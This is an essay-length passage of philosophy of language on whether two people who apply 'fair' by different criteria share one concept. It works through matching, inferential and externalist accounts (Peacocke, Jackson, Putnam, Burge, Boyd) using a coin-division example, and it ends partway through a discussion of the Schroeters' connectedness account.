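# Sharing a concept while applying a word by different criteria

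## What it means to share a concept

In the philosophy of language and mind, a concept is a component of a thought, much as a word is a component of a sentence. Someone who thinks that the black cat is asleep uses the concepts of black, cat and being asleep, and can reuse each in other thoughts. People ordinarily assume that they share many concepts, so that when one person denies what another has asserted, both are thinking about the same thing. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for two people to share a concept. The question belongs to metasemantics, the study of what gives words and concepts their meaning and reference. It is hardest for words like "good", "fair" and "conscious". People apply these words by different principles, which they often cannot state, but draw much the same practical consequences from applying them.

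Two people can utter the same sentence although each produces a separate utterance. In the same way, they can have the same concept if each has a token of one type. Laurence and Margolis (1999) make this point in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* in response to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who objected that ideas in the mind are private, since nobody can have another person's idea. They argue that this confuses types with tokens. Their argument leaves open the hard question of how much two tokens may differ and still belong to one type.

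### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have earned 100 coins together and have to divide them. Ana calls a division fair when each gets the same number of coins. Ben calls it fair when each gets coins in proportion to their contribution to the work. Neither has ever put a rule into words, and if asked for one, each would probably say that people should get what they are due. An observer who watched them judge enough divisions could still work out both rules from their verdicts.

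The table shows Ana's and Ben's verdicts on one proposal, that each of them get 50 coins, for four ways the work might have been divided. They agree about how much work each of them did, and each would give the same verdict no matter which of them had done more. So neither a factual mistake nor self-interest explains why their verdicts differ.

| Contributions | Division that Ben's criterion favours | Ana on a 50–50 split | Ben on a 50–50 split |
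|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50 and 50 | fair | fair |
| 60/40 | 60 and 40 | fair | unfair |
| 70/30 | 70 and 30 | fair | unfair |
| 90/10 | 90 and 10 | fair | unfair |

They agree in one of the four cases, though that proportion depends on which cases are chosen. Two people who always did equal work could divide coins for years and never notice that their criteria differed.

Yet Ana and Ben respond in the same way when they judge a division unfair. Each objects to it, expects the other to answer the objection, and asks to divide the coins again, as Ana does when Ben proposes 60 coins for one and 40 for the other. A judgement's practical role is what it commits or disposes a person to do, feel or demand. In *Normative Concepts*, Eklund describes a "normative role", a psychological role to do with deliberation, motivation and the guidance of action, and he is inclined to think that such a role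 is what makes a concept normative. That view is about what kind of concept something is, and it doesn't settle whether a shared role also makes Ana's concept and Ben's the same.

### Word, concept, conception, criteria and reference

Ana and Ben share a word, but that doesn't settle whether they share a concept. People use the word "bank" for both the side of a river and a lender, which are different concepts. Speakers can also share a concept without sharing a word. Laskowski and Finlay suggest in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics* that the concept English speakers express with "wrong" may also be the meaning of the German "unrecht" and the Swahili "vibaya".

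The reference of a word or concept is the object, kind or property it picks out. Sharing a reference is not enough for sharing a concept, as Frege's best-known example shows. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but "the morning star is the morning star" is a truism, while "the morning star is the evening star" was an astronomical discovery. Someone could accept the truism and reasonably doubt the discovery, so the two expressions must contribute something different to thought.

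A conception is a person's stock of beliefs and associations about what a concept applies to. In Eklund's example, one person has known friendly dogs and thinks of dogs as cuddly, while another has had bad experiences and finds them frightening. The thought that dogs are dangerous may still have the same truth conditions for both. Eklund claims only that a difference in conception does not entail a difference in concept. Dogs are an easy case because these two people would point to the same animals, whereas Ana and Ben would not point to the same divisions.

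Ana and Ben therefore have different implicit criteria, meaning the principles that actually govern how each applies the word. These can differ from the criteria a speaker professes. Ana might sincerely say that fairness is a matter of need, yet approve only equal splits. *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2016) lists several forms implicit criteria can take, including dispositions to recognise or infer, beliefs about model cases, and prototypes built from weighted features. On the view the paper is describing there, the criteria that count are those that would guide a speaker after ideal reflection. If Ben would accept equal splits after thinking through enough cases, one could say that his criterion had been equality all along and that he had been misapplying it. The example assumes that reflection would not change how either of them applies the word.

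### Gallie, Hart and Rawls

The idea that people can hold rival conceptions of a single concept owes much to Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie asked why disputes about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life continue even after everyone has noticed that the parties use the words differently. He answered that for some concepts proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He modelled them on an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height, swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions". Calling a team "the champions" credits it with a valued achievement that has many parts. People can rank those parts in different orders, and nobody can foresee how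 the achievement will change with circumstances. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.

Gallie considered the objection that the teams may not share a concept at all. If one team is attempting fast bowling and another straight bowling, the word "champions" may cover two different concepts, and the teams have no need to quarrel. He conceded that the conditions he had given so far don't rule this out. On his account, the teams share a concept because each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of an exemplar, an earlier team or line of teams whose authority they all acknowledge. He added that keeping the contested word in use is defensible only if it is also plausible that the rivalry helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

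Gallie's account of social justice resembles the disagreement between Ana and Ben. He found just two rival descriptions of social justice in popular use. In one, deserving individuals receive their due. In the other, people co-operate and distribute the product so that everyone who co-operates can have a worthwhile life. He thought that any serious morality contains both, and he contrasted the parable of the talents with the parable of the vineyard, in which labourers who worked all day and labourers who worked an hour receive the same wage. Ben's criterion is merit. Ana's is cruder than Gallie's co-operative ideal, since equal shares need not be enough to live on, but she would side with the owner of the vineyard. However, Gallie names no exemplar for social justice, and his exemplar for democracy is only a long tradition of revolts and reforms, or perhaps several independent traditions.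 When exemplars are this loose, it is hard to tell one contested concept from two concepts with similar histories.

In the chapter *Justice and Morality* of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher Hart (1961) argued that the idea of justice combines a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", with a varying criterion of which likenesses are relevant. The precept is empty without the criterion, because any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. Ana counts herself and Ben as alike because both took part, while Ben counts the difference in their contributions as relevant. Hart compared "just" with "tall" and "warm", whose standard varies with the thing described, so that a tall child may be no taller than a short man. If "just" worked exactly like "tall", Ana and Ben would not be disagreeing, since a boy can be both tall for a child and short for a man. But Hart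 also noted a difference: people can challenge the standard of justice even when the subject stays the same, as Ana and Ben do when they argue over the same 100 coins.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) credits Hart and gives the distinction the form most philosophers now know. People who disagree about the principles of justice have different conceptions of justice. The concept is what these conceptions have in common, and Rawls identifies it by its role in assigning rights and duties and settling the proper division of the benefits of social life. Everyone can therefore agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, while holding different conceptions of which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

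The role Rawls describes is what principles do for a society. It differs slightly from the practical role of "unfair" for Ana and Ben, which concerns what a person does after making the judgement. Principles could play Rawls's role even among people who felt no need to protest when somebody broke them. Rawls also did not offer the distinction as a theory of what makes a concept shared. He said that it "settles no important questions" and that he was not describing ordinary meanings.

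In *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, Brun examines how widely the distinction applies. He grants that it works for a debate about who should vote, where all parties agree that to be enfranchised is to have voting rights but differ over age limits or residence. In other debates, the common core may be missing. Theorists of freedom, for example, disagree even about its formal structure, that is, whether "free" describes a thing by itself or relates it to one or two others. In still other debates, the core may be too general and fix only a wider category within which the parties have different things in mind, as if two people agreed that they were discussing flowers while one meant roses and the other violets.

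The description that Ana and Ben share may be too general. Both want "a division that ignores irrelevant differences", but this may only be a wider category that contains both equal and proportional division. Brun suggests that disputants don't need a common core to avoid talking past each other. It can be enough to start from ordinary usage and agreed cases (here, the first row of the table), even if the accounts they go on to develop yield different concepts.

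### What a shared concept is supposed to explain

The main reason for positing shared concepts is to explain how people can contradict each other. Ana thinks that the 50–50 split, *s*, is fair when the contributions were 60/40, and Ben thinks that it is not. If they use one concept, *F*, their thoughts have the forms *F*(*s*) and not-*F*(*s*), which cannot both be true. If instead Ana's concept is *E*, equal, and Ben's is *P*, proportional, then Ana thinks *E*(*s*) and Ben thinks not-*P*(*s*). Both are right, because 50–50 is an equal split and is not proportional to 60/40. As far as the truth of those two thoughts goes, their dispute would be verbal, arising only because they use a word with different meanings.

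Sharing a concept also matters for testimony. Suppose Ana was away when the coins were divided, and a friend who thinks as Ben does tells her that the division was fair. If Ana and the friend share the concept, she can believe exactly what the friend asserted. If she then infers that the shares were equal, that mistake is her own. If they don't share the concept, she forms a belief that the friend never expressed.

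Joint inquiry also requires that the topic stay the same while opinions about it change. If Ben persuades Ana that contribution matters, she will say that she used to be wrong about fairness. If her concept had changed along with her criterion, this would be false, because her old judgements would have been about equality, and correct. A translator who reports the quarrel in another language has to choose between one word for "fair" and two, and if the translator uses one, Ana and Ben still contradict each other.

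Communication alone is a weaker reason to posit shared concepts than it seems. In *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, Schroeter and Schroeter accept an argument by Matheus Valente and Andrea Onofri that people can communicate and understand each other without precisely matching contents. The Schroeters instead argue for shared concepts from the logical relations between different people's thoughts and within one person's thinking over time, and from the possibility of rational inquiry and debate.

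Some philosophers doubt that thoughts are shared as widely as this suggests. In *The Publicity of Thought*, Onofri discusses arguments by Mark Crimmins, Richard Heck and Brian Loar against the "publicity principle", which holds that different thinkers share many of their thoughts. The arguments use cases like Frege's, in which an astronomer does not realise that the morning star is the evening star. He has two distinct thoughts when he thinks of each that it is bright. Someone who knows they are the same planet seems to have only one thought, and it is unclear which of the astronomer's two it could be.

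### Two demands that pull apart

From contradiction comes the demand that sharing a concept guarantee one subject matter. If Ana and Ben could share the concept of fairness while hers referred to equal divisions and his to proportional ones, they could share it and both be right, and the sharing would no longer explain why one contradicts the other. Schroeter and Schroeter accordingly hold that sameness of concept entails sameness of reference, however different two people's background beliefs. (They set aside words like "here", whose reference shifts with the occasion.)

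Testimony and inquiry require that people be able to share a concept despite large differences of opinion. People ask others for information because others believe things they do not, and they inquire in order to change their minds. If differences of opinion prevented people from sharing a concept, they could learn only from those who already agreed with them, and anyone who changed their mind would also change the subject. There is no obvious limit to how much opinions can differ. As Schroeter and Schroeter point out, a sceptic can reject almost any particular assumption about Emmanuel Macron, even that he is a human being, and still be talking about Macron.

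Either demand is easy to meet alone. If sharing a concept requires people to have the same criteria, they will have a single subject matter as long as criteria fix reference, but very few people will share the concept of fairness. If it requires only that people use the same word and believe they have a common topic, they can differ in any opinion, but nothing ensures that they have one topic. Ana and Ben illustrate the conflict. If their criteria fix what "fair" refers to, they refer to different properties and do not share a concept. If they do share a concept, and it refers to anything (some philosophers deny that evaluative concepts do), then something other than their criteria must fix what it refers to, and in three of the four cases at least one of them applies the concept wrongly.

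Philosophers have responded in four main ways. On a matching account, people share a concept only if their criteria or patterns of inference match, so Ana and Ben have different concepts. A second view is that Ana and Ben share a concept because their uses of "fair" have a common reference or belong to a common history, whatever each of them takes fairness to be. A third view, which R. M. Hare illustrated with a missionary among cannibals, is that they share a concept because it plays the same practical role for both of them, moving them to object to what they call "unfair". Others accept that Ana and Ben don't share a concept and look for another explanation of why their quarrel seems worth having.

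## The view that sharing requires matching criteria

The simplest version of the matching account, which Schroeter and Schroeter state but do not favour, holds that two elements of thought express the same concept if and only if they have exactly the same reference-fixing criterion. A person's criterion is whatever in her understanding would let her pick out what the word applies to in any possible situation, given a full description of the situation and ideal reflection on it. Ana and Ben apply "fair" by different criteria, so on this account the word is ambiguous between them, much as "bank" is ambiguous.

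Most people who overheard the quarrel would find that hard to believe. The account has still had able defenders, because it explains two things that rival accounts must also explain.

### What matching explains

Someone who thinks that the morning star is bright, and then that the morning star is a planet, takes both thoughts to be about one thing without checking. The Schroeters point out that this sameness is obvious to her, that she could not coherently deny it, and that it doesn't rest on evidence. On a matching account, her thoughts seem to be about one thing because she applies the same criterion in both, and they are about one thing because that criterion determines what they refer to. The same explanation applies to two people who share a criterion.

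If a criterion mentions the speaker's surroundings, two people can share it and still refer to different things. For example, the people of two villages may each count as fair whatever their own elders approve, but the elders may approve different divisions. The Schroeters' second version therefore also requires the two people's circumstances to be alike in every respect that affects the reference.

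The account also separates ignorance of meaning from ignorance of fact. Suppose a child calls a division fair whenever the coins are in neat piles. Telling the child which person worked longer will not help, since the child may already know. But a man who calls a 50–50 split unfair because he miscounted the coins will change his verdict after a recount. Defenders of matching can say that the man has the usual criterion and a false belief, while the child has a different criterion.

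But this test puts Ben in the same position as the child, because more facts about the coins or the work would not lead him to agree with Ana's verdicts. Ana may think Ben is badly wrong about fairness, but she is unlikely to think he has not learned the word.

A defender of matching also cannot simply compare the definitions people give, because Ana and Ben would give the same definition but different verdicts, while other people give different definitions and agree about every case. The view is plausible only if it requires people's implicit criteria to match.

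### Peacocke's implicit conceptions

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke at first tied concepts to inferences. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he held that a person has the concept *and* only if she finds it "primitively compelling" to infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and to infer each part from "A and B". She does not derive these inferences from anything else or check them against it. Two concepts differ if their lists of such inferences differ. In *Unpacking a dog*, published in the London Review of Books, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor judged that the book developed the idea that concepts are abilities to recognise or infer about as subtly as anyone could want.

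Following the same rules for a word is not always enough to share a concept. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Anyone who followed both could infer anything from anything. Two people could use "tonk" in exactly the same way without either of them expressing a thought with it. Trafford (2013) explains in *Inference and Rational Commitment* that Peacocke excluded such cases by requiring that the inferences preserve truth. Whether two people share a concept then depends partly on what their word refers to, and not only on the inferences they make with it.

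In *Implicit Conceptions, Understanding and Rationality* (1998), Peacocke argued that people's understanding of a word must go beyond the inferences they already accept, because they can recognise a principle as correct the first time they meet it. He proposed that an implicit conception guides them. In the central cases, this conception is tacit knowledge of a rule for what the word refers to. For "or", the rule is that "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.

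A speaker accepts some sentences containing "or" and rejects others. According to the proposal, the best explanation of this pattern is that she tacitly knows the rule of reference for "or", which shapes her verdicts although she has never formulated it. If someone asks her for a definition, she has to infer one from her verdicts, and she may get it wrong. She might say that "or" always means "one but not both", and still agree that a discount for students or pensioners covers a student who is also a pensioner. Since the rule of reference makes the concept the one it is, she shares the concept with anyone who tacitly knows the same rule, whatever definition either of them gives.

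Witmer (2009), in a review of Peacocke's *Truly Understood*, describes a similar treatment of "oval". The speaker tacitly knows that to be oval is to be the same shape as things of *this* sort, where "this sort" draws on her ability to recognise ovals by sight. Two people who define an oval differently, one as a squashed circle and the other as the outline of an egg, still share the concept if they recognise the same shape.

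In one variation on their story, Ana and Ben do match in this way. Both tacitly follow the rule that shares should reflect effort. Ana believes the partner who got less done was weaker but tried just as hard, while Ben believes that partner was idling. They would give different verdicts and different definitions even though they were following the same rule. We could test for this by convincing Ana that the partner was idling and seeing whether she gives up the equal split.

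In the original story she would not. No fact about the work changes her mind, and she and Ben have in common only the schema that each person's share should be in proportion to whatever entitles people to a share. Ana thinks taking part entitles them, and Ben thinks contribution does. Like Hart's precept about like cases, the schema yields no verdict until someone fills it in, so it can't be a rule that fixes what "fair" refers to. One could fill it in with "whatever *really* entitles people to a share", but then Ana and Ben would need to share the concept of really being entitled, and they apply that by different criteria too.

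Witmer objects more generally that tacitly knowing the rule for a concept already requires having the concept, so Peacocke can no longer explain what having it consists in. Peacocke answers that claims about implicit conceptions remain testable, because each of us can use our own mastery of a concept to work out what someone who had it would think in a given situation. That answer is reasonable for "or" and "oval", but for "fair" it gives Ana and Ben opposite results. Ana would expect anyone who had the concept to approve of equal splits, and Ben would expect them to disapprove.

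*The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions. Reply to Christopher Peacocke* (1998) questions whether there is a deeper level. On that view, an implicit conception is just the pattern of practical inferences a person makes in using a word. If so, people who define a word differently can still share an implicit conception, but people whose considered verdicts differ, as Ana's and Ben's do, cannot.

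Other critics argue that people can share a concept even if they differ in their most basic inferences. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and A to B. Trafford reports Timothy Williamson's argument that, even if McGee was mistaken, we should not say that he failed to understand the rule. A defender of implicit conceptions can reply that McGee's everyday verdicts about "if" probably come from the same tacit rule as everyone else's, and that only his theory differs. This reply is plausible for McGee, who objected to a special class of sentences, but it doesn't help with Ben, whose everyday verdicts differ from Ana's.

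Trafford's own evidence is weaker. He cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judged "A and B" more probable than A alone, and he concludes that people can think with "and" without following its rules. But ranking probabilities is a different task from drawing an inference, and the same people might well infer A from "A and B". Many participants also admitted the mistake afterwards, as one would expect if their real criterion were the one they apply on reflection.

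### Jackson's network analysis

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson located the matching criteria in a whole body of opinion. As Laskowski and Finlay describe his view, moral words get their meaning from their place in a theory, folk morality, as the theoretical terms of a science do from theirs. Folk morality consists of three kinds of platitudes. Some connect moral words with each other, for instance that nobody is owed an unfair share. "Input" platitudes go from observable situations to moral words, for instance that taking a partner's coins by force is unfair. "Output" platitudes go from moral words to responses, for instance that people object to what they judge unfair.

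To find out what "fair" refers to, we write all the platitudes as one long statement, M(fair, wrong, owed, …), and replace each moral word with a variable to get M(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …). We then look for the properties that come closest to making the statement true when they replace the variables. "Fair" refers to the property that replaces *x*₁. Any single platitude can be revised, because the properties only need to make the statement as a whole close enough to true.

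Ana and Ben would currently write down different platitudes. But Jackson takes the meaning of "fair" from mature folk morality, which is what people's present opinions would become after enough debate and critical reflection. If Ana and Ben would end up with the same theory, then on his view they already mean the same thing by "fair", however much they disagree now.

Whether "fair" refers to the same property for Ana and Ben depends on whether reflection would lead their views to converge. Jackson took ordinary moral thinking to include the assumption that it would, but he allowed that this assumption might be false. The description of Ana and Ben assumes that it is false in their case. They would then have two different mature theories, and "fair" would refer to one property in Ana's and another in Ben's.

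One might try to save a common meaning by keeping only the platitudes that they both accept, such as that people who do equal work should get equal shares and that nobody who worked should get nothing. The trouble is that too many properties fit. Suppose two people contribute *a* and *b*, both more than zero, and the first gets this many coins:

100 × *a*ᵏ / (*a*ᵏ + *b*ᵏ)

The formula gives Ana's equal division when *k* = 0 and Ben's proportional division when *k* = 1. The table shows the results, rounded to whole coins, for these and two other values of *k*.

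| Value of *k* | Contributions 50/50 | Contributions 60/40 | Contributions 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ana) | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 55 and 45 | 75 and 25 |
| 1 (Ben) | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 | 90 and 10 |
| 2 | 50 and 50 | 69 and 31 | 99 and 1 |

Every value of *k* from zero up satisfies both platitudes. The output platitude does not narrow the choice, since people with any of these criteria could object to what they judge unfair. Laskowski and Finlay mention a general form of this difficulty, the "permutation problem", which is that the description of the network may fit more than one set of properties. More platitudes would rule out some values of *k*, but Ana or Ben would reject any platitude that ruled out 0 or 1.

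Jackson's move to mature theory also weakens the first argument for matching, which relied on a speaker's ability to tell, without investigation, that two thoughts concern the same thing. If her real criterion is the one she would reach at the end of a debate that nobody has held, she can't easily know what it is, let alone whether someone else's matches it. The Schroeters make a version of this point against matching accounts generally. They argue that the more a theory allows people to be wrong about what they are referring to, the less obvious their ultimate criteria are to them. Ana immediately hears Ben's "fair" as her own word, and she can't be doing so by comparing their dispositions under ideal reflection.

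### The objection from holism

So far Ana and Ben have differed in one principle, but real people differ in many of the inferences they draw with a word, and a matching account has to specify which differences matter. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore examined an argument that there is no good way to do so. The argument assumes that some of a person's inferences make up her concept. It adds the claim, which W. V. Quine made famous, that no principled line separates what is true by meaning from what is true as a matter of fact. Without such a line, there is no reason to count only some inferences, so all of them count.

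If every inference a person draws with a concept helps make up that concept, almost nobody shares a concept with anybody. Suppose Ana infers from "this division is fair" that her grandmother would approve of it. A friend agrees with her about which divisions are fair but has no opinion about her grandmother. Ana and her friend would then have different concepts of fairness. Ana would also lose her own concept if she learned that her grandmother disliked equal splits. Fodor and Lepore did not accept this conclusion, and Fodor thought the mistake was to assume that inferences make up concepts at all.

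The argument is incomplete as it stands, because the lack of a sharp line does not show that everything falls on one side of it. There is no sharp line between a few coins and a heap, yet two coins are not a heap. Defenders of matching still need to explain which inferences count. Peacocke can begin to do this by counting those that the rule of reference explains, and Witmer thinks this could make the choice look less arbitrary. Ana's inference about her grandmother would then not count.

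The problem is more serious for Jackson. Laskowski and Finlay suggest that on his view the unit of meaning may be the network, with no separate concepts for individual words. If so, and Ana's and Ben's mature theories differ over "fair", then their uses of "owed", "deserve" and "wrong" also belong to different networks. They would have no moral vocabulary in common because they disagree about how to divide some coins.

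Rey (2010), in *Concepts versus conceptions (again)*, grants that people's conceptions vary widely and looks to externalist theories to explain what their concepts have in common. A defender of matching cannot give that answer, because they have to find the common element in people's criteria. Even a good way to separate the inferences that matter for sharing a concept from those that don't would not make Ana's and Ben's criteria match, because they disagree about which divisions are fair, and any plausible way would count that disagreement as relevant.

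### Similar concepts in place of identical ones

A natural response is that people's concepts may never match exactly, and that people understand one another because their concepts are similar enough. The friend with no opinion about Ana's grandmother would then have nearly the same concept as Ana, and Ana's own concept would change slightly as she learned things.

Fodor replied in *Concepts* (1998) and elsewhere that similarity presupposes the identity it is supposed to replace. Suppose Ana and Ben have similar concepts of fairness because both infer from "unfair" that the coins ought to be divided again. We can count this as the same inference only if we assume they mean the same by "ought" and "divided". If those concepts are also only similar, explaining their similarity will require further inferences containing further concepts. Fodor and Lepore made a related objection to Paul Churchland,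 who represented concepts as positions in a space with many dimensions and their similarity as closeness. They argued that two people's positions can be close only if those positions are in the same space, with the same dimensions.

The reply is strong against anyone who holds that every inference counts, because they have no fixed point from which to measure. It is weaker against someone who allows a few fixed points. Ana's and Ben's criteria are easy to compare, since both assign coins given people's contributions, and an observer can measure the contributions and the coins without using either person's concept of fairness. On the scale in the table, Ana is at 0 and Ben is at 1. The comparison does rely on identity, but only that of the coins and the work. There may be no neutral scale for criteria that depend on whether someone consented, deserved something or took advantage.

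If the notion of similarity between concepts makes sense, people whose concepts match imperfectly can still learn a good deal from one another's testimony, and how much they learn depends on how close the match is. If Cara's criterion has *k* = 0.9 and contributions are 60/40, she calls a division fair when it gives about 59 coins to one partner and 41 to the other. If she tells Ben that an absent partner got a fair share, his estimate of that share will be off by about one coin, whereas Ana's would be off by about nine.

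Similar criteria cannot replace matching criteria as the test of whether people share a concept. In a line of eleven people, with Ana at one end and Ben at the other, values of *k* rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With contributions of 60/40, each person's fair division differs from the next person's by about one coin. If that is close enough for neighbours to have the same concept, then Ana has the same concept as her neighbour, who has the same concept as the next person, and so on to Ben. Denying that Ana and Ben have the same concept then requires rejecting the principle that if one person has the same concept as a second, and the second has the same concept as a third, the first has the same concept as the third.

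The retreat also fails to restore contradiction, which was the main reason for positing shared concepts. Ben calls an exact 60–40 split fair, and Cara, using a slightly different criterion, calls it unfair. On a matching account, both have said something true, even though their concepts are nearly identical. When two people know the same facts and apply their own criteria correctly, they give different verdicts only in cases where their criteria give different results, and in every such case a matching account makes both of them right, however small the difference between their concepts.

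## The view that experts, the world and a word's history secure sharing

Externalists reject the assumption behind matching accounts that a person's own understanding of a word alone fixes what it refers to. They hold that reference depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, so two people with different criteria can refer to the same thing and, on many versions of externalism, share a concept of it. If this is true of "fair", Ana and Ben could be disagreeing about the same thing even though they judge divisions by different rules.

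### Putnam on water, elms and gold

In *Meaning and Reference*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that earlier theories of meaning made two assumptions that nothing satisfies together. The first was that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of.

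Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is a compound with a long formula, which he shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there speak English, call the liquid "water", and cannot tell it from H₂O at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so a speaker on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs and thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam held that they were nonetheless talking about different liquids, just as their descendants who knew the chemistry were in 1950.

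His explanation starts from how people teach the word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", meaning that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what the community has been calling "water". Finding out which samples are the same liquid may take a lot of science. A speaker on Earth in 1750 would have called a glass of XYZ "water", and he would have been wrong by the standard he was already using.

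Other people can also help fix what a speaker refers to. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he used the word "elm", it still applied to elms and not to beeches. Similarly, many people have reason to care whether a ring is gold, but only a few need to know how to test it, and the rest can rely on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, whereas earlier philosophers had thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone.

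Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, concluded that a word's meaning cannot be the concept a speaker associates with it, because his own concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. He used "concept" for something in the speaker's head, close to what Rawls called a conception. His examples show how people with different conceptions can refer to the same thing, but they don't by themselves show that such people share a concept in the sense needed for one to deny exactly what the other asserts.

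### Burge's patient

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the Mental*, took that further step. He described a patient, whom later writers call Bert, who has many true beliefs about arthritis but falsely believes that he has it in his thigh. When Bert's doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

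Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history and private thoughts, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. Burge concluded that the man in this community has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about the wider class, which philosophers have since named "tharthritis". Since nothing inside the man differs, the difference in his beliefs must come from how people around him use the word.

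The review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses this point to correct Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". On Burge's view, the two men think different thoughts, and those thoughts are in their heads, but their surroundings help determine which thoughts they are. Bert and his doctor therefore share the concept of arthritis before the doctor corrects him. The doctor denies exactly what Bert believes about his thigh, even though they would have applied the word differently.

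The standard reply from defenders of matching is that Bert's willingness to be corrected shows that his real criterion for arthritis was whether the relevant experts call it "arthritis". On this view, his own understanding does fix the reference, through a rule that mentions other people. Schroeter and Schroeter set out this reply and then reject it.

This reply can explain why Bert and his doctor refer to the same disease, but it makes shared concepts rarer. Bert identifies arthritis by what doctors call it and his doctor does not, so they have different criteria and hence different concepts. Two laymen rarely have the same criteria either. Suppose both defer about elms to the staff of one botanical garden, but if the staff disagreed, one would follow the director and the other the senior botanist. A matching account counts their different verdicts in that possible situation as a difference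 in concept, even if the staff never disagree. Experts also adjust their use to that of the community. If Bert defers to doctors and the doctors defer to a community that includes Bert, their criteria are circular and do not determine what "arthritis" applies to.

### Who the experts on fairness would be

Burge's argument relies on Bert's readiness to be corrected, and Ana and Ben show no such readiness. A dictionary might define a fair division as one that gives people what they are due, which neither of them denies. They might agree to let an arbitrator settle the matter, but that would be a different kind of deference, because if the arbitrator ruled for Ben, Ana could hand over the coins and still think the division unfair. Bert, by contrast, stops believing that he has arthritis in his thigh when his doctor corrects him.

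Putnam allowed that some words, "chair" for example, involve no division of linguistic labour. "Fair" may be another. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) argues that people don't defer to scientists about the true nature of what their moral words refer to, and don't think they should. They revise their views about what is good or just as their moral theory changes, and they take findings from psychology or biology into account only when those findings are relevant under that theory.

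Some people treat a priest, a judge or a sacred text as an authority on fairness. In a community where everyone accepted the same authority, Burge's argument might apply to "fair" much as it does to "arthritis". But Ana and Ben share no such authority, and people who argue about fairness often also disagree about whom to trust.

### Boyd on what regulates a moral word

On Putnam's account, the liquid in the lakes fixed what people were talking about when they said "water", even in 1750, when there were no experts to rely on. The American philosopher Richard Boyd applied a similar idea to moral words.

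*Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes the simplest causal theory, on which "right" refers to the property people first gave that name, provided that speakers have passed the word on without a break, each intending to refer to the same thing as the speaker before. But it is hard to imagine a first occasion on which somebody pointed at fairness and named it. Boyd instead held that a moral word refers to the natural property (one open to ordinary empirical investigation) that causally regulates its use, meaning that the property continues to influence how people use the word.

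Boyd requires this regulation to be a way of acquiring knowledge. Roughly, he holds that a word refers to a kind or property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of it. The best-known objection to Boyd imagines a planet where a different property regulates moral words. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, discussions of this objection typically neglect the requirement about knowledge.

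Boyd (1991) also argued that we should treat many social kinds as we treat water. If a social kind is important in explanation or prediction, people discover its definition rather than settle it by convention, because the causal structure of the world determines which properties belong together. If fairness is such a kind, Ana and Ben could both be wrong about its definition, as people were about water before chemistry.

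It is easy to construct an example in which this works. Suppose that partners who do most of the work but get half the coins tend to leave, as do partners whose share falls sharply when they are ill. Over several generations, a town's people make exceptions to both equal and proportional division, and their judgments of fairness come to track which divisions keep partners willing to work together. "Fair" might then refer to that property for everyone in the town, including two stubborn people who still divide coins by a simple formula.

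But several properties might regulate the word at once, such as reducing resentment, rewarding effort and protecting the weak. The property with the strongest influence may also be the wrong referent. In a village where one landowner punishes anybody who complains, people may become very good at recognising the divisions he will tolerate, and may come to call those "fair". Boyd's condition does not clearly exclude the property of being tolerated by the landowner, since the villagers track it accurately. Yet a villager who says that the divisions he tolerates are unfair doesn't seem to be making a mistake about what "fair" refers to.

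*Good on Twin Earth* avoids this result by holding that moral words refer to the *normatively* significant kinds that regulate people's moral beliefs, not to the kinds that matter for causal explanation. What the landowner tolerates may explain a good deal about the village without being morally important. But Ana and Ben would then have to settle which kinds are normatively significant, and they are likely to disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the coins.

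Even if a single property regulated everybody's use of "fair", Ana's and Ben's uses would share only a reference, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" do. That would not explain why each takes it for granted that the other is talking about the same thing.

### Files and traditions

Schroeter and Schroeter's connectedness account starts from this impression, which they call the appearance of "de jure" sameness because the identity seems guaranteed rather than discovered. Someone who remembers a childhood acquaintance called Emmanuel, and suspects that he grew up to be Emmanuel Macron, does not have this impression. Even after confirming the suspicion, they could still conceive of being wrong.

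When someone does have the impression, as in an ordinary train of thought about Macron, it lasts only while they are thinking about him. Once they ask whether *this thought* was about the same man as *that thought*, they can doubt that it was.

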